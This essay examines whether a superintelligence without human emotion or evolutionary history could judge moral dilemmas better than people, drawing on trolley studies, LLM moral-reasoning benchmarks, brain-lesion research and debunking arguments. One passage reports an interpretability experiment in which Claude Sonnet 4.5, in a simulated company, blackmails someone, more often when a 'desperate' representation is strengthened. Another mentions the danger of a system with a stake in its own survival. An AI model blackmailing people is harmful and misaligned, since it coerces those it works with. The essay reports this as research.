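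The order effect in the trolley cases may come from an attempt to be consistent. Someone who has just condemned pushing the hiker may notice that diverting the boxcar also kills one person to save five, and rate it more harshly to match. Someone who starts with Switch hasn't yet made that comparison. This would be a sensible way to reason, but it also means that a person trying to make her judgments fit together can end up with different views depending on which case she considers first. That casts some doubt on the hope that reflective equilibrium will lead careful people to the same answers.

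Schwitzgebel and Cushman haven't found a level of expertise that keeps people's judgments from being swayed by the order in which dilemmas are presented. But they doubt that order would sway a philosopher like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known work on the trolley problem.

### Reflective people and sacrificial dilemmas

Philosophers resist some tempting mistakes better than most people. Psychologists measure this with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems whose intuitive answer is wrong. For example, if five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The answer is five minutes, but many people say 100. *One Way To Do Philosophy* reports that in a sample of 4,000 people, those with philosophical training did up to three times as well on such tests as those without. So the skill that helps philosophers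 solve the widget problem doesn't seem to stop the wording of the disease problem from influencing their answers.

Psychologists have also compared scores on these tests with answers to sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether to harm one person to save several. People with higher scores are often more willing to make the sacrifice, although the link is modest and varies with the test and the dilemmas. Some patients whose emotions are blunted by brain damage are also more willing to make it, so this willingness is not a reliable sign of clear thinking, and the link does not show that clear thinking favours utilitarianism.

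Telling people to reflect can also push them the other way. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's follow-up, people told to reflect judged Push and especially Drop more harshly than those given no such instruction. They were also less likely to rate the two trolley cases the same (39 per cent compared with 54 per cent). Perhaps a habit of reflection has a different effect from a few extra seconds of it, or people use the time to find reasons for what they already feel. Nobody can say which group judged better without first deciding whether the sacrifice is right.

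### Grading the reasoning of language models

Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, graded how language models reason about dilemmas rather than which option they choose. They collected 1,000 scenarios. In some, a person wants advice, and in others, an AI system has to act. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for grading the reasoning, at least 20 for each scenario, and each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3. A rubric for the doctor's dilemma might give three points for noticing that Nora hid her brother's dose and subtract three for advising the doctor to steal a dose from another ward.

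OpenAI's language model GPT-oss-120b checked which criteria each response met. Using a model as the judge carries some risk, because Choi and colleagues found that models chose GPT-5's options far more often than human-written ones. Here, though, the model was checking criteria that people had written.

The researchers also tested whether the rubrics favour one side of a dilemma. Experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two sides scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference well within chance. Since the rubrics are fair to both sides, a high score can't show that a model reached the right verdict.

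Chiu and colleagues tested 14 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. They graded each model's thinking trace, the notes it produces before answering. On average, the models met 81 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but only 48 per cent of those for logical process, which covers how a reasoner weighs considerations against one another. Gemini 2.5 Pro met 27 per cent of the logical criteria, despite Google's success with it in maths and coding competitions. In a case about AI chess tutors, it failed to connect two points the scenario raised: students who rely too much on the tutor may stop thinking for themselves, and they may then do worse in their next tournament.

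This is good evidence that ability in maths and coding doesn't guarantee a high score on moral reasoning. Chiu and colleagues go further and argue that general ability doesn't predict the scores at all. They compared the moral reasoning scores with results on four popular tests, which cover users' preferences, general knowledge, maths and coding, and found correlations between −0.25 and 0.22. But with only 14 models, these correlations are very imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.22 runs from about −0.36 to 0.67, so the study could have missed a fairly strong link. Companies such as Google and OpenAI also generally release only summaries of their models' thinking, which may leave out steps that would earn points under the rubric.

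Whether larger models do better depends on whether the score penalises length. On the ordinary score, the largest model wasn't the best in any of the five families the researchers compared. They suspect that smaller models meet more criteria because they write out steps that larger ones work through without writing down. They therefore also calculated points per 1,000 characters, so a model that averages 60 points with 4,000 characters gets 15, while one that averages 40 points with 2,000 characters gets 20. On this score, the largest model was the best in four of the five families. Neither score is right for every reader, since a hospital ethics committee might want every step on paper, while a doctor on a night shift would prefer the short version.

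A good thinking trace doesn't guarantee good advice either. The correlation between the scores for traces and final answers was 0.47 with the length penalty and 0.21 without it, and neither was statistically significant. All these results describe models from 2025, so they can't show how well the stronger models of 2026 reason about dilemmas.

### Choosing to do nothing

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. In the first experiment of *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave the same 22 dilemmas to language models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. An earlier version of the study names GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. In moral dilemmas, they usually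 endorsed inaction and showed a stronger omission bias than people did.

In a second experiment, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found the same bias again. They also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a bias that people did not show. Rephrasing a question could therefore change these models' decisions even when the physical action stayed the same.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines whether larger models handle moral dilemmas better. One of its scenarios concerns a badly injured deer. In the first version, a friend is waiting for permission to put the deer down, and the question is whether to tell him to go ahead. In the second, he is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop him. Answers aimed at ending the deer's suffering should be yes and then no, while answers aimed at keeping it alive should be no and then yes. A model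 that answers no both times has chosen inaction regardless of what happens to the deer.

The team used 218 such pairs, chosen because a language model gave conflicting answers to them when playing different kinds of moral philosopher. In the table, B stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size.

| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
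|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

In all three model families with two sizes, the larger model was much more likely to choose the same outcome both times. This is the clearest sign in these studies that more capable models judge more consistently, though Lee and colleagues warn that training may explain part of the difference. Measuring only omission bias would miss some inconsistency. Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely chose inaction both times, but it often chose action both times, which is just as inconsistent about the outcome.

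Most of these models are fairly old, but Lee and colleagues also tested five frontier models. These too showed more omission bias on the chosen scenarios than on random ones, so newer models still show some of this bias.

Extra reasoning helped only when it came before the model's first answer. Asking a model to state the relevant moral principle before answering reduced omission bias and made its choices more consistent, although it also chose to act both times more often. Asking a model to answer, argue against its answer and then answer again increased omission bias on average. Lee and colleagues suggest that once a model has committed to inaction, it may use further reasoning only to defend that choice.

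However, saying no twice isn't always a mistake. Someone might think it is wrong to order a killing but not wrong to let a friend go through with one. Many philosophers believe that doing harm is morally different from allowing it, and others deny this. Anyone who calls the pattern a bias is taking a side in that dispute, at least where the distinction could matter. Lee and colleagues say their measure doesn't imply that either action or inaction is morally better.

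### Yes and no in newer models

Nobody defends the word "no" as a moral consideration, so a tendency to say it is easier to count as an error. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models for this tendency: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5; OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna; and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and a model from the Gemini 3.1 line. Varying the amount of reasoning produced 23 configurations, which together answered questions about 20 dilemmas more than 1.3 million times.

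A model that answers "yes" when asked whether it approves of an action should answer "no" when asked whether it opposes it. Huang measured how far models depart from this on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Without extra reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91. Most of this bias was toward the word "no", and the rest was toward whichever answer was listed last. With reasoning, the bias shrank by 0.70.

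GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased on the same test, with a score of −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, Luna had a bias of 0.42 towards agreeing with whatever the question proposed. More reasoning reduced this bias to 0.22.

The earlier finding therefore holds only partly. The wording of a question still affects newer models, but they no longer share a tendency to say "no", and Sonnet 5 leans towards "yes". Every configuration had at least one measurable bias, and neither size nor release date predicted which models had the most. Opus 5 had almost none with maximum reasoning.

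Huang let the models answer in their own words and used other models as judges to record their decisions. Two judges from different companies agreed on 99.3 per cent of the answers they both scored. The recorded decisions also matched the original models' ratings of each option, with a typical correlation of 0.87. The models' judgements about these dilemmas seem fairly stable, though forcing a yes or no answer can distort them.

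### When readers prefer the machine's advice

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They considered the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

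Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had found something similar with GPT-4 in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. A representative sample of 299 American adults rated moral explanations without knowing who had written them, and scored GPT-4's higher than people's on almost every measure, including virtue and intelligence.

University undergraduates wrote the human explanations in that study, so the comparison was much easier for the model than the one with Appiah. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, argues that the model's style explains its high ratings. If so, readers may have been rewarding polished prose rather than sound judgment. A newspaper columnist also writes to interest a wide audience, and readers may rate an adviser lower for being blunt.

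Neither study provides direct evidence about models released in 2026. *A moral Turing test* (2026) is recent, but it used versions of GPT-3.5, which is older than both models above.

Even if newer models do better still, readers' approval will become a less useful measure as models improve. A superintelligence might notice something about Nora's case that no human reader could follow. Readers might then reject good advice because they couldn't see the reason for it, or accept bad advice because the machine was persuasive.

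### From present trends to a superintelligence

The studies of philosophers are weak evidence that a superintelligence would fail, because the gap in ability between philosophers and chemists is tiny compared with the gap between either group and a superintelligence. Similarly, a study of five-year-olds might find no link between intelligence and skill at calculus, because none of them can do calculus yet.

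A machine could also avoid order effects in a way that people can't, by judging Switch in one copy of itself and Push in another, with neither copy knowing about the other case, and then comparing the results. But this would only reveal the disagreement. If a case is rated 3.2 in one order and 4.2 in the other, the average of 3.7 is more stable than either rating, but the machine would need another reason to think it was more accurate.

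The trend towards consistency in larger models is more encouraging, and it may well continue. If it does, it would lead to a machine whose verdict on Nora and Samir didn't depend on how the doctor phrased her question. But two such machines could still disagree. In Huang's study, maximum reasoning made Opus 5's ratings steadier but shifted its views by only 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1. Gemini 3 Flash reliably ranked the dilemmas differently from the other models, so its disagreement wasn't just noise.

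Most of the models ranked the dilemmas similarly. This might be because capable reasoners converge on the right answers, or because companies train these models on much of the same text, which could produce the same agreement whether or not the answers are right.

The doctor could still track how well a machine advises her, because she can check parts of its advice. She can phone Nora's brother to find out whether he has a dose, and she can reread her notes to see whether she overlooked the details the machine flagged. A long run of successes would give her good reason to trust it on questions like these, but much less reason to trust its advice on how much a promise matters, because none of those successes tested that.

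## Judging without human emotion

The doctor is fond of Nora, and Samir's daughter is still crying in the corridor. Either fact might sway her, though she would agree that neither has anything to do with who should get the drug. A machine that had no favourites and didn't mind the crying might judge the case better. The argument runs like this:

1. Some moral judgments come from emotional responses.
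2. Those responses often react to features that don't matter morally, such as whose family is within earshot.
3. A judgment that depends on such features is unreliable.
4. A reasoner without emotions wouldn't make these mistakes, so it would judge better.

The first three steps are easy to accept in the daughter's case. The doctor already believes that a patient doesn't deserve a drug more because a relative came to the hospital, so correcting her requires no new ethical theory. Step 4 is a much stronger claim, since emotion may prevent some mistakes and cause others, and a reasoner without it does better only if emotion causes more mistakes than it prevents. The doctor's fondness for Nora could bias her, but it could also be why she rereads Nora's chart at three in the morning.

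### Firth's dispassionate observer

Roderick Firth described a well-known modern version of the unemotional judge in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). He proposed that calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine everyone's experiences. It is also disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal.

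A superintelligence might come close to having the knowledge and consistency. But by "dispassionate" Firth meant free of emotions directed at particular individuals, such as jealousy and personal hatred, not free of all feeling. An observer who felt the same compassion for Nora, Samir and every other patient could still qualify. Also, probably no one could vividly imagine Nora's fear without feeling a little of it.

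A machine with no emotions may therefore fit Firth's description less well than one with impartial emotions. His theory defines rightness by how the observer reacts. If those reactions involve feeling, an unfeeling machine could predict them but not have them.

### Greene's two processes

The psychologist Joshua Greene has connected the argument with experiments. In 2001 he and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, and "impersonal" ones, such as whether to divert the trolley with a switch. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion. People who approved of a personal harm also took longer to answer than people who rejected it, as if they had to overcome a first reaction. Other researchers later reanalysed the timings and found that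 this difference came largely from a few dilemmas in which almost everybody quickly rejected the harm.

Greene explains the pattern with a dual-process account. A fast emotional response makes people reluctant to push the stranger, while slower deliberation leads them to compare the number of lives at stake. When deliberation prevails, people are more likely to choose the sacrifice. It seldom prevails in the footbridge case, where as many as 90 per cent of people refuse to push, according to Bartels and Pizarro's *The mismeasure of morals* (2011).

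In later work Greene compared the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Automatic settings are quick and work well for the situations that shaped them, whether through personal experience, culture or evolution. He argues that we should distrust them on problems we have too little experience with, such as how much to sacrifice for people who will live in 300 years, because a gut feeling about such a problem would be right only by luck.

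This claim is narrower than the claim that emotions are unreliable in general. It gives the doctor little reason to ignore her emotions, because hospitals have always run short of drugs and her problem is not new. Where a problem is new, Greene's reasoning also gives some reason to doubt deliberation, because people learned the principles they deliberate with from familiar cases too.

### Patients who feel less

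If emotional aversion stops most people from pushing the stranger, people with blunted emotions should be more willing to push. Koenigs, Young and colleagues tested this with six patients in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007). All six had damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (VMPC), a region low in the front of the brain that people need for normal social emotions. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143, and they still knew the ordinary rules of moral and social life. But a clinician rated five of them as severely lacking in empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth as mildly to moderately so.

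The patients answered yes or no to 50 scenarios, as did 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage to brain areas that matter less for emotion. The table shows how much higher the patients' odds of saying yes were. Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no.

| Scenarios | Number | Compared with healthy people | Compared with other brain-damaged people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | 18 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
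| Impersonal moral | 11 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Personal moral, all | 21 | 2.8 times | 3.3 times |
| Personal moral, high conflict only | 13 | 4.7 times | 5.4 times |

An example of a high-conflict scenario is smothering a baby whose crying would lead soldiers to a group of hidden villagers. If a healthy person had a 50 per cent chance of saying yes to such a scenario, a patient whose odds were 4.7 times as high would have an 82 per cent chance.

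The other eight personal scenarios were easy, such as abandoning a baby to avoid caring for it, and every patient rejected the proposed act in all of them. Healthy readers had rated these scenarios about as emotional as the hard ones, so the patients weren't just approving of whatever upsets other people. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that, without the usual emotional reaction, the patients relied on explicit rules, including rules against harming people and in favour of saving as many as possible.

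The study gives fairly good evidence that emotion causes some moral judgments rather than just accompanying them, although it included only six patients. Other findings support this. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes research in which healthy people were less likely to endorse the harm if they had a stronger skin response to the dilemma, a sign of emotional arousal. VMPC patients showed no such response before endorsing it. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, were by contrast more aroused than other people and approved of fewer sacrifices.

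None of this shows which group judged better, and VMPC patients are also a poor model of a clear-headed machine. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. VMPC patients reject unfair offers more often than other people, which costs them money. Koenigs and colleagues explain that the damage weakens social emotions such as guilt but leaves people prone to anger when provoked. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that reduced emotion is too simple an explanation for both results, and adds that the game involved real money whereas the dilemmas had no consequences.

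The patients also seem to overlook intentions, which most people think matter. Suppose a man puts what he believes is poison in a colleague's coffee, but it turns out to be sugar. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that VMPC patients tend to judge such cases by the outcome. Impaired emotion may not be the only cause, because the damage may also make it hard for them to think about anything they can't currently perceive.

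Another problem with using these patients to predict how an unfeeling machine would judge is that they had normal emotions until adulthood, and learned right from wrong with the help of those emotions. According to *The neurobiology of moral sense*, similar damage before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour and an insensitivity to the future consequences of decisions. A machine that had never had emotions would need another way to learn what the adult patients already knew before the damage.

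### Callousness and the greater good

Psychopathy also involves shallow emotion and little empathy or guilt, so Greene's account suggests that psychopaths should endorse more sacrifices. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people. The psychopaths showed the same pattern of judgments as the other two groups, and all three judged personal harms less permissible than impersonal ones. Cima and colleagues concluded that people can judge dilemmas normally without normal emotional processing.

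Bartels and Pizarro suspect that offenders give the answers they think an average person would give, because they worry about how long they will stay locked up. They instead studied 208 undergraduates, who had no such worry. Each student responded to 14 dilemmas and rated statements such as "I like to see fist-fights". Students preferred the sacrifice more if they had more psychopathic traits (a correlation of 0.38), were more Machiavellian, meaning cynical and manipulative (0.35), or found life less meaningful (0.21). Psychopathic traits account for only about 14 per cent of the variation in the answers.

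The wording of the question may explain part of the conflict between these studies. Koenigs and colleagues, like Bartels and Pizarro, asked people whether they *would* do the act. A person can think pushing the stranger is wrong and still expect to do it. The title of another study gives its main finding: *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*.

However, in *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern for the greater good*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) asked people what they *should* do from a moral point of view, and still found a link between endorsing sacrifice and psychopathic traits. The link was somewhat weaker, with a correlation of 0.29 among 194 Americans. People who endorsed sacrifice were also more lenient about an executive who padded his expenses by $3,000 a year.

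A sincere utilitarian might not care about some rules about expenses, so Kahane and colleagues ran a second study, with 283 people, that measured concern for others more directly. They asked participants how much of an imagined $100 bonus they would give to a charity for people in poor countries. Utilitarians think we should give generously to such charities, but participants who endorsed more sacrifices said they would give slightly less (a correlation of −0.12), and the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for psychopathic traits. Participants were also more willing to sacrifice someone when doing so would also save their own life, which shouldn't matter to an impartial judge.

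People who make large sacrifices for strangers in real life don't seem cold. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* cites studies in which people who had given a kidney to a stranger were better than others at recognising fearful faces and felt more empathic concern.

Bartels and Pizarro point out that the character of a theory's supporters can't show whether the theory is true. They also note that one person may endorse the push after thinking carefully about the five workers, and another because killing the stranger doesn't bother him much. Paytas (2014), in *Sometimes Psychopaths get it Right*, defends the utilitarian answer against the suggestion that its supporters discredit it. That defence is fair, but it requires an independent reason to think the answer is right. Without one, we can't infer from callous people's preference for an option whether emotion was distorting everyone else's judgment.

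### Did anyone find a new solution?

Participants in these studies could only accept or reject an act the researchers described. In Koenigs and colleagues' study, they pressed a yes or no button within 25 seconds, and in Bartels and Pizarro's, they clicked on a scale. Nobody could propose an alternative, such as shouting to the workers on the track. People with blunted emotions chose one of these two options more often, but the studies can't show whether they would have been better at thinking of another.

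The evidence doesn't support the idea that a mind without emotion would see solutions that emotion makes us miss. Emotion could make us miss some, since a frightened person may fix on the first escape route she sees. But it can also prompt us to look for a solution, as when an embryo reminded Yamanaka of his daughters, and a scientist who felt nothing might have had less reason to look.

### Berker's objection

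In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), the philosopher Selim Berker argues that the brain scans add no real support to Greene's case against emotional judgments. Suppose the scans show that our reluctance to push the stranger comes from an emotional reaction to harming someone up close. To conclude that we should ignore that reluctance, we also need the premise that closeness makes no moral difference, which no scan can establish. If we already knew that premise was true, we could reject any judgment that depended on closeness, whichever part of the brain produced it.

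Greene replies that science can still reveal what our judgments depend on, which we often don't know. People are more willing to drop the stranger through a trapdoor by pulling a lever than to push him with their hands, but hardly anyone, on reflection, thinks that using muscle matters so much. People can therefore find a mistake in their judgments by combining an experiment's result with a moral premise they already accept.

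This reply works, but it establishes less than Greene needs. Someone who learns that she treats the push and the trapdoor differently for no good reason can become consistent by approving of both or condemning both, and the experiment doesn't show which is right.

Berker's objection also applies to a superintelligence. Before it could remove distorting emotions from a judgment, it would have to know which features matter morally. In the case of the crying daughter, the doctor can tell it which features matter. In the footbridge case, people disagree about whether it matters that the stranger's body is the means of saving the five. Calling the reluctance to push him a distortion assumes that this doesn't matter.

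### Damasio's patients

The neurologist Antonio Damasio, who worked with Koenigs on the VMPC study, thinks that losing emotion makes people worse at deciding. In *Descartes' Error* (1994) he describes a patient he calls Elliot, whose VMPC was damaged when surgeons removed a tumour. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests. When given a social problem, he could list many options and predict their consequences, but he remarked afterwards that he still wouldn't know what to do. His own decisions were disastrous, and he lost his job, his savings and his marriage. Another patient spent almost half an hour comparing two dates for his next appointment. When Damasio picked one, the patient agreed at once.

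Damasio suggests that feelings mark some options as bad before we start to reason, so that we don't have to consider everything. He and his colleagues tested this with four decks of cards. Two decks gave large wins but lost money overall, while the other two gave smaller wins but made money overall. Healthy players gradually learned to avoid the bad decks, and their skin began to show a stress response before they reached for one. VMPC patients kept choosing the bad decks and showed no stress response beforehand.

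Later experiments made this harder to interpret. Healthy players can often say which decks are bad by the time they start avoiding them, so they may not need a bodily signal. VMPC patients also did much better when researchers rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. Their difficulty may be unlearning a first impression.

A machine could also manage without help from emotion. It can keep a running total for each deck, and if two appointment dates are equally good, it can pick one at random. It would still need a way to ignore most possibilities, but chess programs discard bad moves without feeling anything.

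Elliot had the facts, a list of options and a forecast for each, which are the things a superintelligence would be best at providing, but he still couldn't choose. Choosing also requires something that makes one option count as better than another. In people, emotion seems to do much of this. In a machine, a goal could do it, but then the quality of the machine's moral advice would depend on where the goal came from.

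### Do feelings tell us what matters?

Some philosophers compare emotion to perception. Fear can alert us to danger, and indignation can alert us to injustice, sometimes before we can say what is wrong. The doctor might feel uneasy about her promise to Nora and only then reread her notes and find the line about the brother's pharmacy. On this view, a mind without emotion is partly blind and might overlook something like the poisoner's intention, as the patients did.

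Intelligence may partly make up for missing emotion, though, much as a blind person can learn a great deal about colour. Psychologists sometimes ask people to sort wrong acts into those that would be wrong even without a rule against them, like hitting a child, and those that are wrong only because of a rule, like wearing pyjamas to school. *Psychopaths and blame* discusses a study by Aharoni and colleagues in which offenders knew that exactly half the acts belonged in each group. Intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in their answers. A clever person can notice how others use the word "wrong" and copy the pattern. Even so, offenders with greater emotional deficits did worse.

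A machine that copied the pattern of people's moral judgments would also copy their mistakes. To correct them, it would need some grasp of why certain acts are wrong. It might get this from principles such as "suffering is bad", but people who doubt that a machine can make moral judgments without feeling will ask what it understands by "suffering".

David Hume went further and held that moral judgment gets its content from feeling. The doctor can learn by reasoning that Samir will die and how to prevent it, but she condemns letting him die because of how she feels about it. If Hume was right, a machine with no feelings could predict her moral opinions but would have none of its own. Immanuel Kant held that moral requirements bind every rational being, whatever it feels, and on his view an unfeeling machine could discover them by reasoning.

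The doctor can get some help from a machine without settling this dispute. Even if Hume was right, the machine could point out that she was indignant last month when a colleague favoured an old friend, and that she is about to do the same for Nora.

### Emotion inside language models

An AI may not be free of emotional influence. Lu thinks moral emotions are very unlikely to be the origin of an AI's own ethics, because its capacities are not necessarily linked to those emotions. That could be true of a machine built from explicit principles, but language models learn from human writing, and people often write when they are angry, frightened or grieving.

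In 2026 Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found 171 internal representations of emotion concepts, such as curiosity, frustration and desperation, in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (summarised in Goldenberg and Gross, 2026, *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*). Each is a pattern of activity that the researchers can strengthen or weaken while the model runs. They did this in a simulated company where the model could blackmail someone, which it normally did 22 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 72 per cent when they strengthened "desperate" and weakened "calm", and fell to zero when they did the opposite.

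The representations therefore affect what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues call them functional emotions, meaning patterns of behaviour like those of a person influenced by an emotion, and do not claim that the model feels anything.

Goldenberg and Gross think even this name goes too far. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. They argue that Claude's representations only alter its output, as any other feature of a conversation would. They would accept that a language model had emotions if researchers found a sustained reorganisation of its processing, and they don't think the model would need a body. They also think a crowd can be collectively afraid, even though the fear is spread across many people.

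Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, allows that current models have a limited form of functional emotion, but suggests that a model trained to predict text may learn how fear, anger and shame relate to one another without having any emotional life, because human writing already contains rich information about those relations. Such a model can represent fear while writing about a frightened character. Zare argues that an emotion belongs to the machine only if something is at stake for it. For example, a robot can't ignore a battery that is running out, whereas a model can ignore or contradict a sentence about a low battery.

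These disputes are about whether a model has emotions, but the argument from distortion depends on whether something inside the model affects its judgments as emotion affects ours. A model could feel nothing and still be biased towards the patient whose daughter is crying, because the people whose writing it learned from tend to have that bias.

The blackmail experiment is only indirect evidence about this. It measured what the model did, and a model might blackmail someone while still judging blackmail to be wrong. The researchers also made the model calmer or more desperate, so the experiment doesn't show how a model with no emotional influences would behave.

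It does suggest that developers could adjust such influences one at a time, which nobody can do to a doctor. They might turn down desperation and favouritism but leave concern for every patient unchanged. The result would be closer to Firth's observer than a machine with no emotion would be. This approach could also be safer than giving a machine feelings of its own, since Zare warns that a system with a stake in its own survival can be dangerous. Firth's observer was also supposed to have no personal stake.

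This plan has two difficulties. First, somebody would have to decide which influences count as distortions, which is Berker's point again. Second, weakening a representation might impair the model's understanding as well as change its conduct. Zare notes that the patterns for a speaker's present emotion overlap with those the researchers extracted from stories about other people. Weakening the "desperate" representation might make a model less likely to blackmail anyone, but also slower to notice that Nora lied because she was desperate.

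Researchers could test for emotional distortion more directly by strengthening and weakening "compassion" in a model and checking whether its verdict on Nora and Samir starts to depend on who is crying. The doctor can run a cruder test herself by removing the daughter from her description of the case and asking again in a new conversation.

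## Judging without human evolutionary history, and testing the result

Suppose the doctor is at home and the last dose belongs to her. Her daughter will die without it, and so will two toddlers next door, who are small enough that the one dose would save them both. Most people think she may save her daughter, and many would think it monstrous not to.

Evolution could explain why they think so. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping relatives can spread when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds the loss to the helper. A daughter's relatedness to her mother is a half, while the toddlers' relatedness to the doctor is close to zero, so natural selection would have done little to make the doctor's ancestors care about unrelated children.

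A superintelligence would have no children or ancestors. If the doctor favours her daughter only because of how her ancestors survived, a mind without that history might see that she ought to save the toddlers. This is a debunking argument, which says that a belief is unjustified because its cause has nothing to do with its truth. If a man learns that he expects a horse to win only because a hypnotist planted the idea, he no longer has a reason to bet on it. The horse might still win, though, and the doctor might still be right to favour her daughter.

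### Street's dilemma

Street (2006) extends this kind of argument to nearly everything people value in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She argues against realism about value, the view that some truths about what is good, or what we have reason to do, do not depend on any of our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection.

Street begins with judgments that people make almost everywhere: that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that they should return favours, and that they have reason to shun or punish someone who harms them. Creatures with the opposite values would attack their young and reward their enemies, and would leave few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem inclined to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them. She thinks natural selection shaped moral judgments indirectly, by giving people simpler tendencies,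 such as a pull towards protecting their young, that influenced the judgments they later put into words. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, mothers might not blame a male for killing their offspring.

A realist has to say how these pressures relate to the independent truth about value. If there is no relation, our values could match that truth only by luck, like a boat that sets out for Bermuda and drifts with the wind and tides. Street points out that when people reflect on a value judgment, they can test it only against their other value judgments, together with the facts. If evolution distorted all their value judgments, the ones they use to correct the others are distorted too.

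The realist could say instead that ancestors who grasped the truth about value survived better. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a better one is that a judgment helped our ancestors because of what it led them to do, whether or not it was true. A person gains partners by returning favours, much as a flytrap gains insects by snapping shut. Street's hypothesis explains the same behaviour without assuming any independent truths.

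Street concludes that we should give up realism, not that all our values are unjustified. If the truth about value depends on our attitudes, nobody needs to explain a lucky match between the two. She also says that her argument depends on evolutionary speculations and that she is sceptical about their details.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, replies that the dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had. The example is the belief that pain is bad. If pain is bad, evolution led us to a true belief, even though it favoured the belief only for its effects. If pain isn't bad, we are badly mistaken, but we would be mistaken whatever had caused the belief. This argument shows how evolution could have led us to the truth, but a realist has to assume that pain is bad to show that it did.

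*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) gives another common reply, that the argument would also undermine realism about reasons for belief. Evolution shaped our sense of what counts as good evidence as well as our sense of what is worth doing, yet few people would accept that what the evidence supports depends on our attitudes. Anyone who wants a superintelligence to use evidence to correct our evolved morals therefore needs a debunking argument that doesn't also undermine our judgments about evidence.

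### Does impartial benevolence survive?

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick found two principles equally compelling: that each person should pursue their own good, and that each person should promote everyone's good impartially. Hauskeller (2015) explains in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics* that this conflict stopped Sidgwick from concluding that utilitarianism was the only rational answer to what we ought to do.

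De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) argue in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* that the conflict can be resolved in favour of impartiality. They think evolution explains why people favour themselves and their families, but not why anyone believes that one person's good matters no more than another's. Someone who acted on that belief would often help strangers instead of her own children. But evolution did give people a general ability to reason, because reasoning helps in many ways. The same ability lets mathematicians prove theorems that never helped anyone survive, and it could have let people grasp impartial benevolence.

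If this is right, the doctor should distrust her conviction about her daughter and keep the principle that all three children count equally, so she should give the toddlers the dose. That conclusion would shock most parents, but it needs no new ethical theory, since utilitarians have accepted the principle for more than two centuries.

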